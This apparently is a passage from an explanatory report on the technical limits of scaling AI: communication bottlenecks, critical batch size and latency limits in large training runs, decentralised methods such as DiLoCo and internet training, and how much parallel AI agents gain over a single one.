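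Many clusters run into trouble far earlier. *When Scaling Fails* (2026) describes training jobs that scale well to a small number of servers and then level off. Developers often respond by changing the batch size or the learning algorithm, although the cause may be in the network. *X-MoE* (2025) gives an example from Frontier, an American supercomputer. The time chips took to exchange data was fairly stable between 32 and 256 chips, then rose sharply. With 512 or 1,024 chips, most exchanges took less than a tenth of a second, but some took more than half a second. A rack on Frontier contains up to 256 chips, and the researchers suspect that traffic between racks was competing with other users' jobs, so they limited expert parallelism to 256 chips.

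### Waiting for the pipeline to fill

Pipeline parallelism wastes time even on a perfect network. If the whole batch moves through 16 stages together, only one stage works at any moment and the chips are idle 94% of the time. Engineers therefore cut the batch into m microbatches and send them through one after another. The last of N stages waits N − 1 steps for the first microbatch and then works for m steps, and the backward pass has the same pattern in reverse. The idle share is:

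(N − 1) / (N − 1 + m)

With 16 stages and 16 microbatches, this is 15/31, or 48%. With 64 microbatches it falls to 15/79, or 19%. But microbatches can only shrink so far, because a chip normally has to read its weights from memory again for each one. When the microbatches are too small, reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic.

One remedy is to give each stage several separate groups of layers. With 12 layers and three stages, the first stage would normally take layers 1 to 4. If it takes layers 1, 2, 7 and 8 instead, each microbatch goes through the pipeline twice, and the pipeline fills in half the time. Making i passes reduces idle time as much as using i times as many microbatches, provided there are at least as many microbatches as stages. Sixteen stages with 16 microbatches and four passes are idle only 19% of the time, but they exchange data about four times as often as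 with one pass.

A newer schedule removes all the idle time. During the backward pass, each stage computes a gradient for its inputs, which the previous stage needs, and a gradient for its own weights, which no other stage needs. Qi and colleagues realised in 2024 that stages could postpone the second calculation until they would otherwise be idle. Their schedule needs at least 2N − 1 microbatches for N stages, or 31 for 16 stages, and roughly twice the memory of the schedule with several passes. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the extra memory negligible in large clusters. The need for many microbatches is harder to avoid, and the size of the batch limits how many there can be.

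### When is a batch too big?

A bigger batch gives more chips something to do. It also gives a better estimate of the gradient, since it averages over more examples. But once the estimate is good, making it slightly better hardly improves the update. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derive an approximate formula for the largest improvement that one update can make with batch size B:

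improvement = maximum improvement / (1 + B_noise/B)

B_noise is roughly the batch size at which the random error in the gradient is as large as the gradient itself. Doubling a batch much smaller than B_noise almost doubles the progress per update, while doubling a much larger one doubles the computation for almost no gain.

Over a whole training run, this produces a trade-off between the number of updates, S, and the number of examples, E:

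(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the smallest number of updates that can reach a given level of performance, however large the batch, and E_min is the smallest number of examples, however many updates the run takes. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min. Since E = B × S, the trade-off simplifies to

S = S_min + E_min/B

This has the same form as Amdahl's law, with batch size in place of the number of processors. A bigger batch shrinks the second term but leaves S_min unchanged.

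| Batch size, relative to critical | Examples, relative to minimum | Updates, relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

At the critical batch size, a run takes twice the minimum number of examples and twice the minimum number of updates. Making the batch ten times as large cuts the number of updates by 45% but takes 5.5 times as much computation.

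The largest useful batch size varies widely between tasks. McCandlish and colleagues found that it ranged from tens of thousands of examples for image recognition to millions for agents that play the video game Dota 2. They expected it to depend mainly on how well the model already performs, with model size having little direct effect.

Later experiments on language models suggest that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training data. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights. The critical batch size barely changed when they made the model larger and kept the data fixed, but it rose roughly as the data to the power 0.47 when they kept the model at 302 million weights and trained it on more data. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, fitted a similar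 law to hundreds of models trained at the chip company Cerebras and found an exponent close to one half, despite using a different architecture and dataset, among other changes. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also finds that the number of updates needed to reach a target depends on the amount of data and hardly at all on model size.

This agreement is encouraging, but Zhang's and Bergsma's models had at most 3.3 billion weights, and frontier models are far larger. The critical batch sizes are also hard to compare, because Zhang and colleagues define theirs as the size at which a run takes 20% more data than it would with perfect scaling, while McCandlish uses 100%. By the formula above, Zhang's threshold is only about a fifth of McCandlish's.

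The best batch size also changes during a run. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) took copies of two OLMo language models saved at different points in training, one with 1 billion weights and one with 7 billion. They trained each copy a little further with several batch sizes to find the largest batch that didn't noticeably worsen the result. This size was near zero at the start, rose quickly and levelled off at around 16.8 million tokens for both models. They then trained the smaller model again, doubling the batch size twice along the way, and got a slightly better result with 43% fewer updates.

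In the same experiments, Merrill and colleagues found that a popular shortcut underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude. The shortcut estimates the critical batch size from the random variation in the gradient, so developers don't have to compare many training runs. The trade-off between updates and examples has better support. Bergsma and colleagues found that it fitted their runs well, except at very small batch sizes.

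### The two sequences that chips can't share

Each update starts from the weights the previous update produced, so the updates must happen in order. Within an update, each layer needs the output of the layer before it, and the backward pass has to go through the layers in reverse. Pipelines keep all the stages busy with different microbatches, but each microbatch still passes through the layers one at a time.

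These two sequences get longer as models grow. Developers who want the best model for a given amount of compute usually increase weights and data together, at about 20 tokens per weight. A run with 10,000 times the compute then has 100 times the weights and 100 times the data. If the critical batch size grows as the square root of the data, the batch can be 10 times larger and the run needs 10 times as many updates. The number of layers also grows, by a factor of about 3.5 if developers follow past practice. The chain of steps is then 35 times longer, so each step must be 35 times faster for the run to finish in the same time. Gustafson's law therefore helps only partly.

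Latency limits how fast each step can be. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* works out the limit for a model with P weights. Training on 20P tokens in batches of B takes 20P/B updates. Each block of layers involves two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and, in this simplified account, two in the backward pass, and the chips must communicate after each one. If each takes at least t seconds and there are L blocks, an update takes at least 4Lt seconds. For a run to finish in time T, it must satisfy:

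P ≤ T × B / (80 × L × t)

Epoch AI assumes a latency of 9 microseconds, 120 blocks, batches of 4 million tokens and three months of training. Each update then takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so the run has time for about 1.8 billion updates. The largest model that can be trained in that time has nearly 400 trillion weights and takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP to train. Under these assumptions, adding more chips would not make a larger run possible.

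Today's runs are far from this limit. At the speed Apertus reached on 4,096 chips, a batch of 16.8 million tokens took about 5.7 seconds, more than a thousand times longer than Epoch AI's minimum.

### How large could a training run get?

As a training run uses more chips, bandwidth becomes a problem long before latency does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that searches for the fastest way to divide a training run of a given size among chips. They relied on a theoretical model because an experiment would take millions of chips. Their main scenario assumes a three-month run on Nvidia H100 chips in servers of eight, 20 tokens of data per weight, and a batch size that grows as the one-sixth power of training compute. They also assume that chips never fail and that work is spread evenly among the model's experts, so real clusters will probably do worse.

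In this model, utilisation begins to fall noticeably at around 10^28 FLOP. The simulated threshold, defined as the point where utilisation drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain, is 2 × 10^28 FLOP for an ordinary model and 7 × 10^28 FLOP for a mixture of experts.

Utilisation falls because the pieces of work become too small. When a chip multiplies two square matrices, halving their sides cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter. At 8-bit precision, an H100 can do about 300 multiply-add operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory, so the matrices must measure roughly 900 by 900 to keep it fully occupied. Links between chips impose a similar minimum size, and a larger cluster has to cut the same matrices into smaller pieces.

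The best specialised networks available in 2024 could raise the threshold to about 10^30 FLOP, at which point latency begins to reduce utilisation. At around 10^31, latency rules out larger runs altogether. The simulator gives these thresholds for ordinary models with different hardware:

| Hardware | Run size at which utilisation starts to fall (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100 servers with a standard network | 2 × 10^28 |
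| All latencies ten times lower | 1 × 10^29 |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10^31 |
| Latencies ten times lower, unlimited network bandwidth | 9 × 10^31 |

The improvements help much more together than separately, because once one bottleneck is removed, the other becomes the limit. Technology similar to today's may not allow much more than a tenfold cut in latency. Epoch AI notes that since 2017 latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of hardware performance.

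Extra chips still increase the amount of work done after a training run passes the first threshold. While bandwidth is the constraint, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Ten times as many chips would then do 4.6 to 5.6 times as much work. Once latency is the constraint, ten times as many chips do no more work.

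### Larger batches, shallower models

Both limits depend strongly on a few quantities. In the simplified formulas, the largest possible run is proportional to

(B × T / L)²

where B is the batch size, T the duration of the run and L the number of blocks. Doubling the usable batch size or halving the depth of the model allows a run four times as large. Tripling the duration from three months to nine allows one nine times as large, although developers can only do that once.

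The assumption about batch size affects the estimate most. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported in 2024 that the best batch size grows as about the cube root of training compute. If the critical batch size grows that fast, the threshold at which utilisation starts to fall rises from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Using the law of Zhang and colleagues, Epoch AI gets 3 × 10^30 FLOP, which is still more than a hundred times the original estimate. This lower figure seems more credible than 3 × 10^33, because Bergsma's team independently found nearly the same exponent as Zhang's and showed that the amount of training data explains the useful batch size better than compute does.

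Better learning algorithms might allow still larger batches. Most developers have used AdamW, a standard rule for turning gradients into updates. Muon is a newer alternative. *Muon* (2025) reports that it needs 10 to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same performance, and that this advantage persists or grows as the batch gets larger. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon with a large batch reached a lower error than AdamW with a smaller one, without AdamW's sudden spikes in error. The researchers increased the batch gradually early in training, as Merrill's results would suggest. These gains are useful, but neither result shows that the critical batch size grows faster with Muon, and that growth rate matters most at very large scale.

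A wider model with fewer layers would shorten the other sequence, because chips can split a wide layer between them but can't run successive layers at the same time on the same text. Zhang and colleagues found that adding width and adding depth had similar effects on the critical batch size, so shallower models probably wouldn't need smaller batches, but their quality might be lower. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used models trained by other researchers to infer how depth grows, and those researchers hadn't tested whether their choice of depth was best.

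Developers could also train a smaller model on more data. Bergsma and colleagues found that this can be faster when batches are large, because more data raises the critical batch size. In their experiments, a model with 266 million weights and 80 tokens per weight needed less time and compute than one with 610 million weights and 20 tokens per weight. That calculation assumes that an update takes less time in a smaller model. Near the latency limit, an update takes about the same time however wide the model is, so large models trained on less data have the advantage.

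All these limits assume that the chips share their gradients at every update. Letting groups of chips train separately for a while avoids some of the communication but also changes the learning algorithm.

### How close are developers to the limit?

When Epoch AI published its analysis in 2024, the largest known training run had used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch expected runs to reach the threshold of 2 × 10^28 FLOP in around three years. That was slightly too soon, because at Epoch's own growth rate of 4 to 5 times a year, the 400-fold increase would take about four years. At fivefold annual growth from the 2024 figure, the largest run would use about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in late 2026 and reach the threshold in mid-2028.

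The largest data centre gives a rough upper bound on current training runs. If all of Colossus 2, with its 1.5 million H100 equivalents, trained one model for three months at 40% utilisation, the run would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, a quarter of the threshold. So the forecast fall in utilisation is close enough to matter for the next few generations of models, but there is no sign that it has already happened.

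Newer hardware can raise or lower the threshold. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system connects 72 chips through NVLink, compared with eight in a standard H100 server, so more of the heavy communication can stay on fast links. But faster chips need more data per second. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations, the H100 has a slightly lower threshold than the older A100 (2 × 10^28 FLOP, compared with 3 × 10^28) because its arithmetic improved more than its memory and network did. Their H100 forecast therefore doesn't necessarily apply to newer systems.

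Cost may limit training runs before bandwidth or latency does. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars. If cost scales in proportion to compute, a run at the 2 × 10^28 FLOP threshold would cost at least $20 billion.

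## Can computers in different places train one model?

A training run in one data centre can use only as many chips as the site can power. Linking several sites avoids this limit, but signals take longer to travel between sites, and the links usually carry far less data than the network inside a building.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives the delay in optical fibre as 5 microseconds per kilometre. Over 1,000 km the delay is 5 milliseconds, more than 500 times the 9 microseconds assumed earlier for an exchange inside a data centre. Tensor parallelism, which splits every matrix between chips, needs about 480 exchanges per update in a model with 120 blocks. The delays from these exchanges total 4.3 milliseconds in one data centre and 2.4 seconds over 1,000 km. Data parallelism exchanges gradients only once per update, so a few milliseconds hardly matter.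 Developers who link distant sites therefore usually keep a full copy of the model at each one.

Bandwidth is a bigger problem. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips can exchange 28.8 terabits a second with other machines, nearly 3,000 times as much as a 10-gigabit business internet connection carries.

Suppose two sites train a model with 100 billion weights. At 16 bits each, the gradients take up 1,600 gigabits, so sending them over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes 160 seconds. If each update takes 10 seconds to compute and the sites exchange gradients after every one, the chips work for 10 seconds out of every 170, or 6% of the time. If the sites exchange data once every 500 updates, they compute for 5,000 seconds and then wait for 160, so they lose 3% of their time. With many sites, an all-reduce sends almost twice as much data per site, which raises the loss to about 6%.

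### Training apart and then averaging

Exchanging data so rarely changes the learning algorithm, because the copies of the model drift apart. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo* (short for "distributed low-communication"), found a way to bring them back together without losing much of what each has learned. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ_old.
2. Each site trains on its own share of the data for H updates, with an ordinary learning rule such as AdamW, and sends nothing.
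3. Each site subtracts its new weights, θ_m, from the old ones.
4. The M sites average these differences: Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ_old − θ_m).
5. A second learning rule, the outer optimiser, treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ_old. Every site copies the result and starts the next round.

For example, if a weight starts at 1.00 and two sites change it to 0.90 and 0.94, the differences are 0.10 and 0.06, and their average is 0.08. Simple averaging would set the weight to 0.92. DiLoCo's outer optimiser uses momentum, which carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, so a weight that has been falling for several rounds falls further. In the experiments, this worked much better than simple averaging.

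Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on a model with 150 million weights, using eight workers that exchanged data every 500 updates. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between when it guesses the next one, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02. Ordinary training with the same amount of computation did worse (15.30) when it used batches eight times as large, and better (14.72) when it made eight times as many updates, which took eight times as long. Going from eight workers to 64 took eight times as much computation but lowered DiLoCo's perplexity only to 14.96.

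### Removing the waits

DiLoCo sends less data in total but still sends it all at once, while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) splits the model into groups of layers and sends one group at a time. Sites keep training while the data travels and blend in the result when it arrives. They also use only 4 bits for each number they send.

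In one example, a model with 100 billion weights has 108 layers in 36 groups of three. Each group takes up about 1.4 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link can carry in just over a second. An update takes 10 seconds, so the chips don't have to wait for the transfer. In simulations of a model this size, links of 1 to 5 gigabits a second were enough to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, while ordinary data parallelism needed about 300. The simulations left out traffic inside each data centre.

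With streaming, slow or broken machines still delay training, because every site has to keep pace with the others. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) lets groups of chips run at their own speeds. A central program collects weights from the groups that are ready, waits briefly for others, and gives more influence to groups that have processed more text. A group that fails rejoins later with up-to-date weights.

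In an experiment on two generations of Google's chips, the model averaged 37.6% on image tests when the central program always waited for all eight groups, but the chips spent only 84% of their time on useful work. When the program went ahead as soon as one group was ready, the chips lost no time, but the score fell to 25.7%. Adding the brief wait raised the score to 37.0%, and the chips still lost no time.

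In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, training split across eight independent groups of chips spent 88% of the cluster's time on useful work. Ordinary training spent 58% when it could continue with fewer chips after a failure, and 27% when it couldn't. The 58% is the fairer comparison, though *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the method, compares the 88% with the 27%.

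Google has also used the method to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Douillard reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods. He presumably means conventional methods over the same slow links, so the figure isn't evidence that four distant sites are faster than one large one.

### How much quality is lost?

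Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trained models of many sizes with both the original DiLoCo and ordinary data parallelism in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. Both runs in each pair used the same amount of text, about 20 tokens per weight, and DiLoCo's copies exchanged data every 30 updates. The table gives the error (loss) of ordinary training and the percentage by which DiLoCo's was higher or lower.

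| Weights | Ordinary training | DiLoCo, 2 copies | DiLoCo, 4 copies | DiLoCo, 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

These percentages look tiny, but error falls slowly as compute grows. Charles and colleagues fitted the error of ordinary training as

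L = 18.129 × N^(−0.0953)

where N is the number of weights. Compute grows as N² if the data grows with the model, so making up for a 0.3% higher error takes about 6% more compute. Making up for 1.1% takes about a quarter more.

The penalty shrinks as models get larger, and Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo scales better than ordinary training. The larger runs support this for two copies. With four copies, the fitted curves imply that DiLoCo should overtake ordinary training at around 4 billion weights, but it was still 0.3% behind at 10 billion. The researchers took the settings for the largest models from their scaling laws instead of tuning them, which may explain some of the gap.

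The number of copies matters more for very large networks. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one copy to eight has the same effect as dividing compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as one site for the same result. Nobody has tested this with close to 10,000 sites, and the 2023 results with 64 workers suggest that the returns from adding more may fall quickly.

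DiLoCo also works with larger batches. In Charles's fits, the best batch size grows as model size to the power 0.28 with ordinary training and 0.44 to 0.51 with DiLoCo. Larger batches would reduce the number of sequential updates and ease the limit set by the critical batch size. But most of the increase in the exponent appears even with a single copy, so a developer with one large data centre could benefit too.

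### Training over the internet

Single-site training relies on a fast network with a known layout, identical chips, and machines that rarely fail, according to *Agora* (2026), which describes a system for training over the internet. Volunteers on the internet can't guarantee any of these. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight V3 with ordinary data parallelism would take 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second.

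Several groups have nevertheless trained large models this way. The table shows three runs, with compute calculated as 6 FLOP per weight per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Time spent computing | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 82% | 32.7% |
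| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | not given | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 94.5% | 67.1% |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes its training run as the largest of its kind. It reports that the model slightly outscored Meta's LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU (67.1% to 65.6%) but did worse on some other tests. LLaMA-2-70B came out in 2023 and was trained on nearly twice as much text, though the two models' training data also differed in quality. Covenant-72B is good evidence that training over the internet can produce a competent model, but this method hasn't produced one near the frontier.

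Each participant in Covenant's run supplied at least eight Nvidia B200 chips and trained for 20 minutes before exchanging data. Out of every 4,096 weight changes, it sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, which cut the data by a factor of 146. It saved the rest and added them to later rounds, so small changes could build up until they were large enough to send.

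Lidin and colleagues say that exchanges took 70 seconds on average, with each participant limited to downloading 500 megabits a second and uploading 110. That is hard to reconcile with their compression figures, which imply that each participant's changes would still take up about 2 gigabytes. Downloading them from 19 others at 500 megabits a second would take about ten minutes. The 70 seconds would make sense if the limit applied to each of a participant's eight chips. If it applied to the participant as a whole, the chips would have spent far less than 94.5% of the time computing.

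Anyone with suitable hardware could join, so the organisers also had to detect bad contributions. A checking program measured whether a participant's changes reduced the model's error on a small sample of text. If the changes reduced error more on random text than on the participant's assigned text, the program gave the participant a negative score, because they might have copied someone else's work.

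A full copy of a large model is too big for most people's computers. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes how to avoid this problem with mixture-of-experts models by having each machine train only some of the experts. The researchers used this method to train a 2-billion-weight model on 16 separate graphics chips with 48 gigabytes of memory each. Pluralis, a company that works on internet training, has trained an 8-billion-weight model by instead dividing the layers between machines and compressing the layers' outputs up to 100-fold. Dividing layers suits larger models, because doubling a layer's width doubles the data it sends but quadruples its arithmetic.

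Training runs over the internet are still tiny compared with frontier runs. If the growth described earlier continued, the largest training run in late 2026 would use about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly 2,700 times as much as Covenant-72B. Epoch AI estimates that internet training has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up around mid-2031.

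Epoch AI doubts that decentralised training will keep growing this fast for long enough. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second. At that speed, a network could complete a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network has around $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips might support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin got that large by paying people to take part. An AI network would need a similar source of money, and its backers could get more training by spending that money on an ordinary data centre. Paying for enough chips therefore looks like a bigger obstacle than bandwidth.

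### Why reinforcement learning tolerates slow links

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and an update makes the better attempts more likely. Developers use this to teach models to reason. The machines that generate attempts download the model's weights and send back text, and they don't need to exchange gradients or communicate with each other. An attempt 10,000 tokens long takes up about 40 kilobytes at 4 bytes per token, while the gradients in the earlier example took up 200 gigabytes.

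Generating attempts also takes up most of the machines' time. Computing a gradient requires more arithmetic than generating the same text, but generation is slow because the model produces one token at a time and spends much of that time reading its weights from memory. The generators can use a slightly outdated model, often two to five updates old, so they can keep running while new weights arrive.

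INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI described at the end of 2025 as the largest decentralised run of this kind, trained a 32-billion-weight model with attempts from more than 800 machines. These machines used four times as much compute as those that updated the weights, partly because the system discarded any group of attempts that all received the same score. Such groups gave no indication of what to change.

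Some of the work still has to happen in sequence. Each token depends on the ones before it, so at 50 tokens a second a 30,000-token attempt takes ten minutes, however many machines are available. The updates must also happen one after another, and sending out new weights takes time. A 32-billion-weight model at 16 bits per weight is 64 gigabytes, which takes 17 minutes to download at 500 megabits a second. If generators fall too far behind, the model learns from attempts its current version would no longer make.

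The machines that update the weights also limit how much outside compute a run can use. At INTELLECT-2's ratio of four to one, a training cluster can use only four times its own compute from elsewhere. Developers can raise the ratio by making more attempts per update, but extra attempts help less and less once each update has enough good ones to learn from. Prime Intellect, which developed INTELLECT-2, ran its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

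### More compute, or more places to put it?

A company that can lay its own fibre may not need DiLoCo. According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data centre buildings, exchanging gradients in the ordinary way. Nvidia tested a similar approach with a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 km apart.

Epoch AI designed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites are near gas power plants with spare capacity, and 4,800 km of fibre would connect them. The run would use 5 × 10^28 FLOP to train a model with 72 trillion weights on 2,000 trillion tokens. Each update would process a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, so the run would need about 1.8 million updates. To finish in 100 days, it could spend at most 4.8 seconds on each.

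The gradients for 72 trillion weights total 1.15 petabits at 16 bits each. Sending them over links of 6 petabits a second takes 0.19 seconds, and distance adds 0.024 seconds. Together, that is less than 5% of the time per update, even if the chips sit idle during the transfer. Each link would carry 30 times as much as a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

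This makes a strong case that developers can buy enough bandwidth between sites for fairly little money. The batch size is less certain because it comes from extending Bergsma's law to a training set far larger than any in his experiments. If the largest useful batch were ten times smaller, each update would take half a second to compute, and exchanging gradients would add more than 40% to that time. Exchanging them less often would then be much more attractive.

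Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites as long as they can get enough power. A training run across several sites has more links that can fail, and the company needs permits in more places. But utilities find 10 gigawatts hard to supply at one location, and in the United States, grid connection requests above 200 megawatts take more than 55 months to process. Several smaller sites might therefore get power sooner than one large one.

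For companies that already run large data centres, linking sites mainly relieves limits on power and location. It adds compute to a single model only if no single site can supply enough. The sites still have to share one batch and make their updates in the same order, so the limit on useful batch size is the same as for chips in one building. Distance also makes every exchange take longer, so training reaches the latency limit sooner.

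Looser methods such as DiLoCo can add compute that would otherwise stand idle. In one of Google's tests, a training run normally used four groups of chips and could use eight for half of its computation. Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 25% less time, while ordinary data parallelism saved no time because adding groups and communicating with them took too long. With 16 groups instead of eight, Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 38% less time. The total computation stayed the same, so the spare chips produced a model of similar quality sooner.

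## Do many AI agents working in parallel achieve more than one?

The data centre that trained a model can then run many copies of it at once. Each copy becomes an agent when a scaffold gives it tools and a task. Adding another agent requires only the chips to run it, so the number of AI workers can grow far faster than the number of trained people.

A new copy of an AI agent starts with the same weights as the others and can read the same files before it begins, while a new employee may need months to learn a company's code. Agents can also pass on what they learn. In *ENPIRE* (2026), several coding agents each controlled a robot and tried to improve its training program. They copied and merged each other's successful changes through Git, a standard tool for tracking versions of code, and found a reliable program much sooner when more agents and robots worked at once. People also share code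 through Git, but they can't copy a colleague's skills, whereas developers can train a model on what some copies have discovered and send the new weights to all of them.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, expects these advantages to produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. But he points out that the number would still be limited, because agents have to choose different things to work on, learn from each other's results and combine their work. Choosing different things is especially hard for identical copies, and making the same discovery twice adds nothing. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together might have developed quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein.

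### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks worked on the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), his book about the experience, he stated what is now called Brooks's law: adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop work to train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. A team of n members has n(n − 1)/2 possible communication channels between pairs, which is 45 for 10 members, 4,950 for 100 and 499,500 for 1,000.

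Copies of a trained model need little of the training that new human team members do, but adding them creates just as many communication channels. Suppose every agent posts a 500-token note each hour and reads all the others. In a team of 10, each agent reads 4,500 tokens an hour and the whole team reads 45,000. In a team of 100, each reads 49,500 and the team reads about 5 million. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured token use in teams of agents that built web applications. Tokens per agent fell as the teams grew to about eight members, then rose as they grew further.

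However, not every pair of agents has to communicate directly. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents communicated only through a shared datastore, and results kept improving up to 128 agents. The paper attributes the plateaus in earlier studies to agents that read without limit. No agent in this system waits for another, so one that fails does little harm. Seven working agents scored 19.4% with or without an eighth that failed at every step.

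### Many independent attempts

Agents can also work without communicating at all. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success, 50 give 92% and 100 give 99.4%. This helps only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. Picking one of the hundred answers at random still gives only a 5% chance of being right. Repeated attempts therefore suit tasks with an automatic check, such as making a program run faster or writing a proof that a computer can verify.

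Many tasks have scores instead of a simple pass or fail. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, work out the return from keeping the best of N attempts. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best for large N is about

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

When agents attempt a task independently and only the best result is kept, the expected best result improves very slowly as attempts are added. If results are normally distributed, it is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for 10 attempts, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000, so each tenfold increase in compute adds less than the one before. In one set of experiments, 50 agents achieved between 81% and 100% of the improvement that 100 agents did.

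### Why voting levels off

When there is no automatic way to check answers, developers can run several copies of a model and take the most common answer. If each copy is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the most common answer from a large enough number of copies is almost always right. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose a test has 100 questions. Each copy of the model has an 80% chance of answering 70 of them correctly, question by question, and a 20% chance on each of the other 30, which involve a misconception the model picked up in training. All copies that get a question wrong give the same wrong answer. A single copy scores 62% on average. The table compares three methods: a majority vote on this test, a majority vote among copies that have a 62% chance of being right on every question, and a perfect checker that recognises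 any correct answer.

| Copies | Vote, independent errors | Vote, shared misconceptions | Perfect checker, shared misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 68% | 66% | 84% |
| 11 | 80% | 70% | 97% |
| 101 | 99% | 70% | 100% |

When the copies share misconceptions, voting can't exceed 70% accuracy, because extra votes only make the wrong answer more certain to win on the other 30 questions. The checker can still find the occasional copy that gets those questions right.

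Peer review gives some idea of how alike AI answers are. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of human experts. This overlap means that a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person, although the scientists who checked the reviews judged 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers to be correct.

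### One agent or a team?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison. It first appeared in December 2025, and a later version covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Every arrangement had the same tools and instructions and about the same total budget, averaging 4,800 tokens of reasoning per trial.

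They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work alone, and a program joins their outputs together without comparing them.
- A centralised team has a manager that assigns work and checks the results.
- Members of a decentralised team debate with each other until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a manager, but its members can also talk to each other.

The table shows how often single agents succeeded on each benchmark, and how far above or below that rate the worst and best kinds of team scored.

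| Benchmark | Single agent | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |

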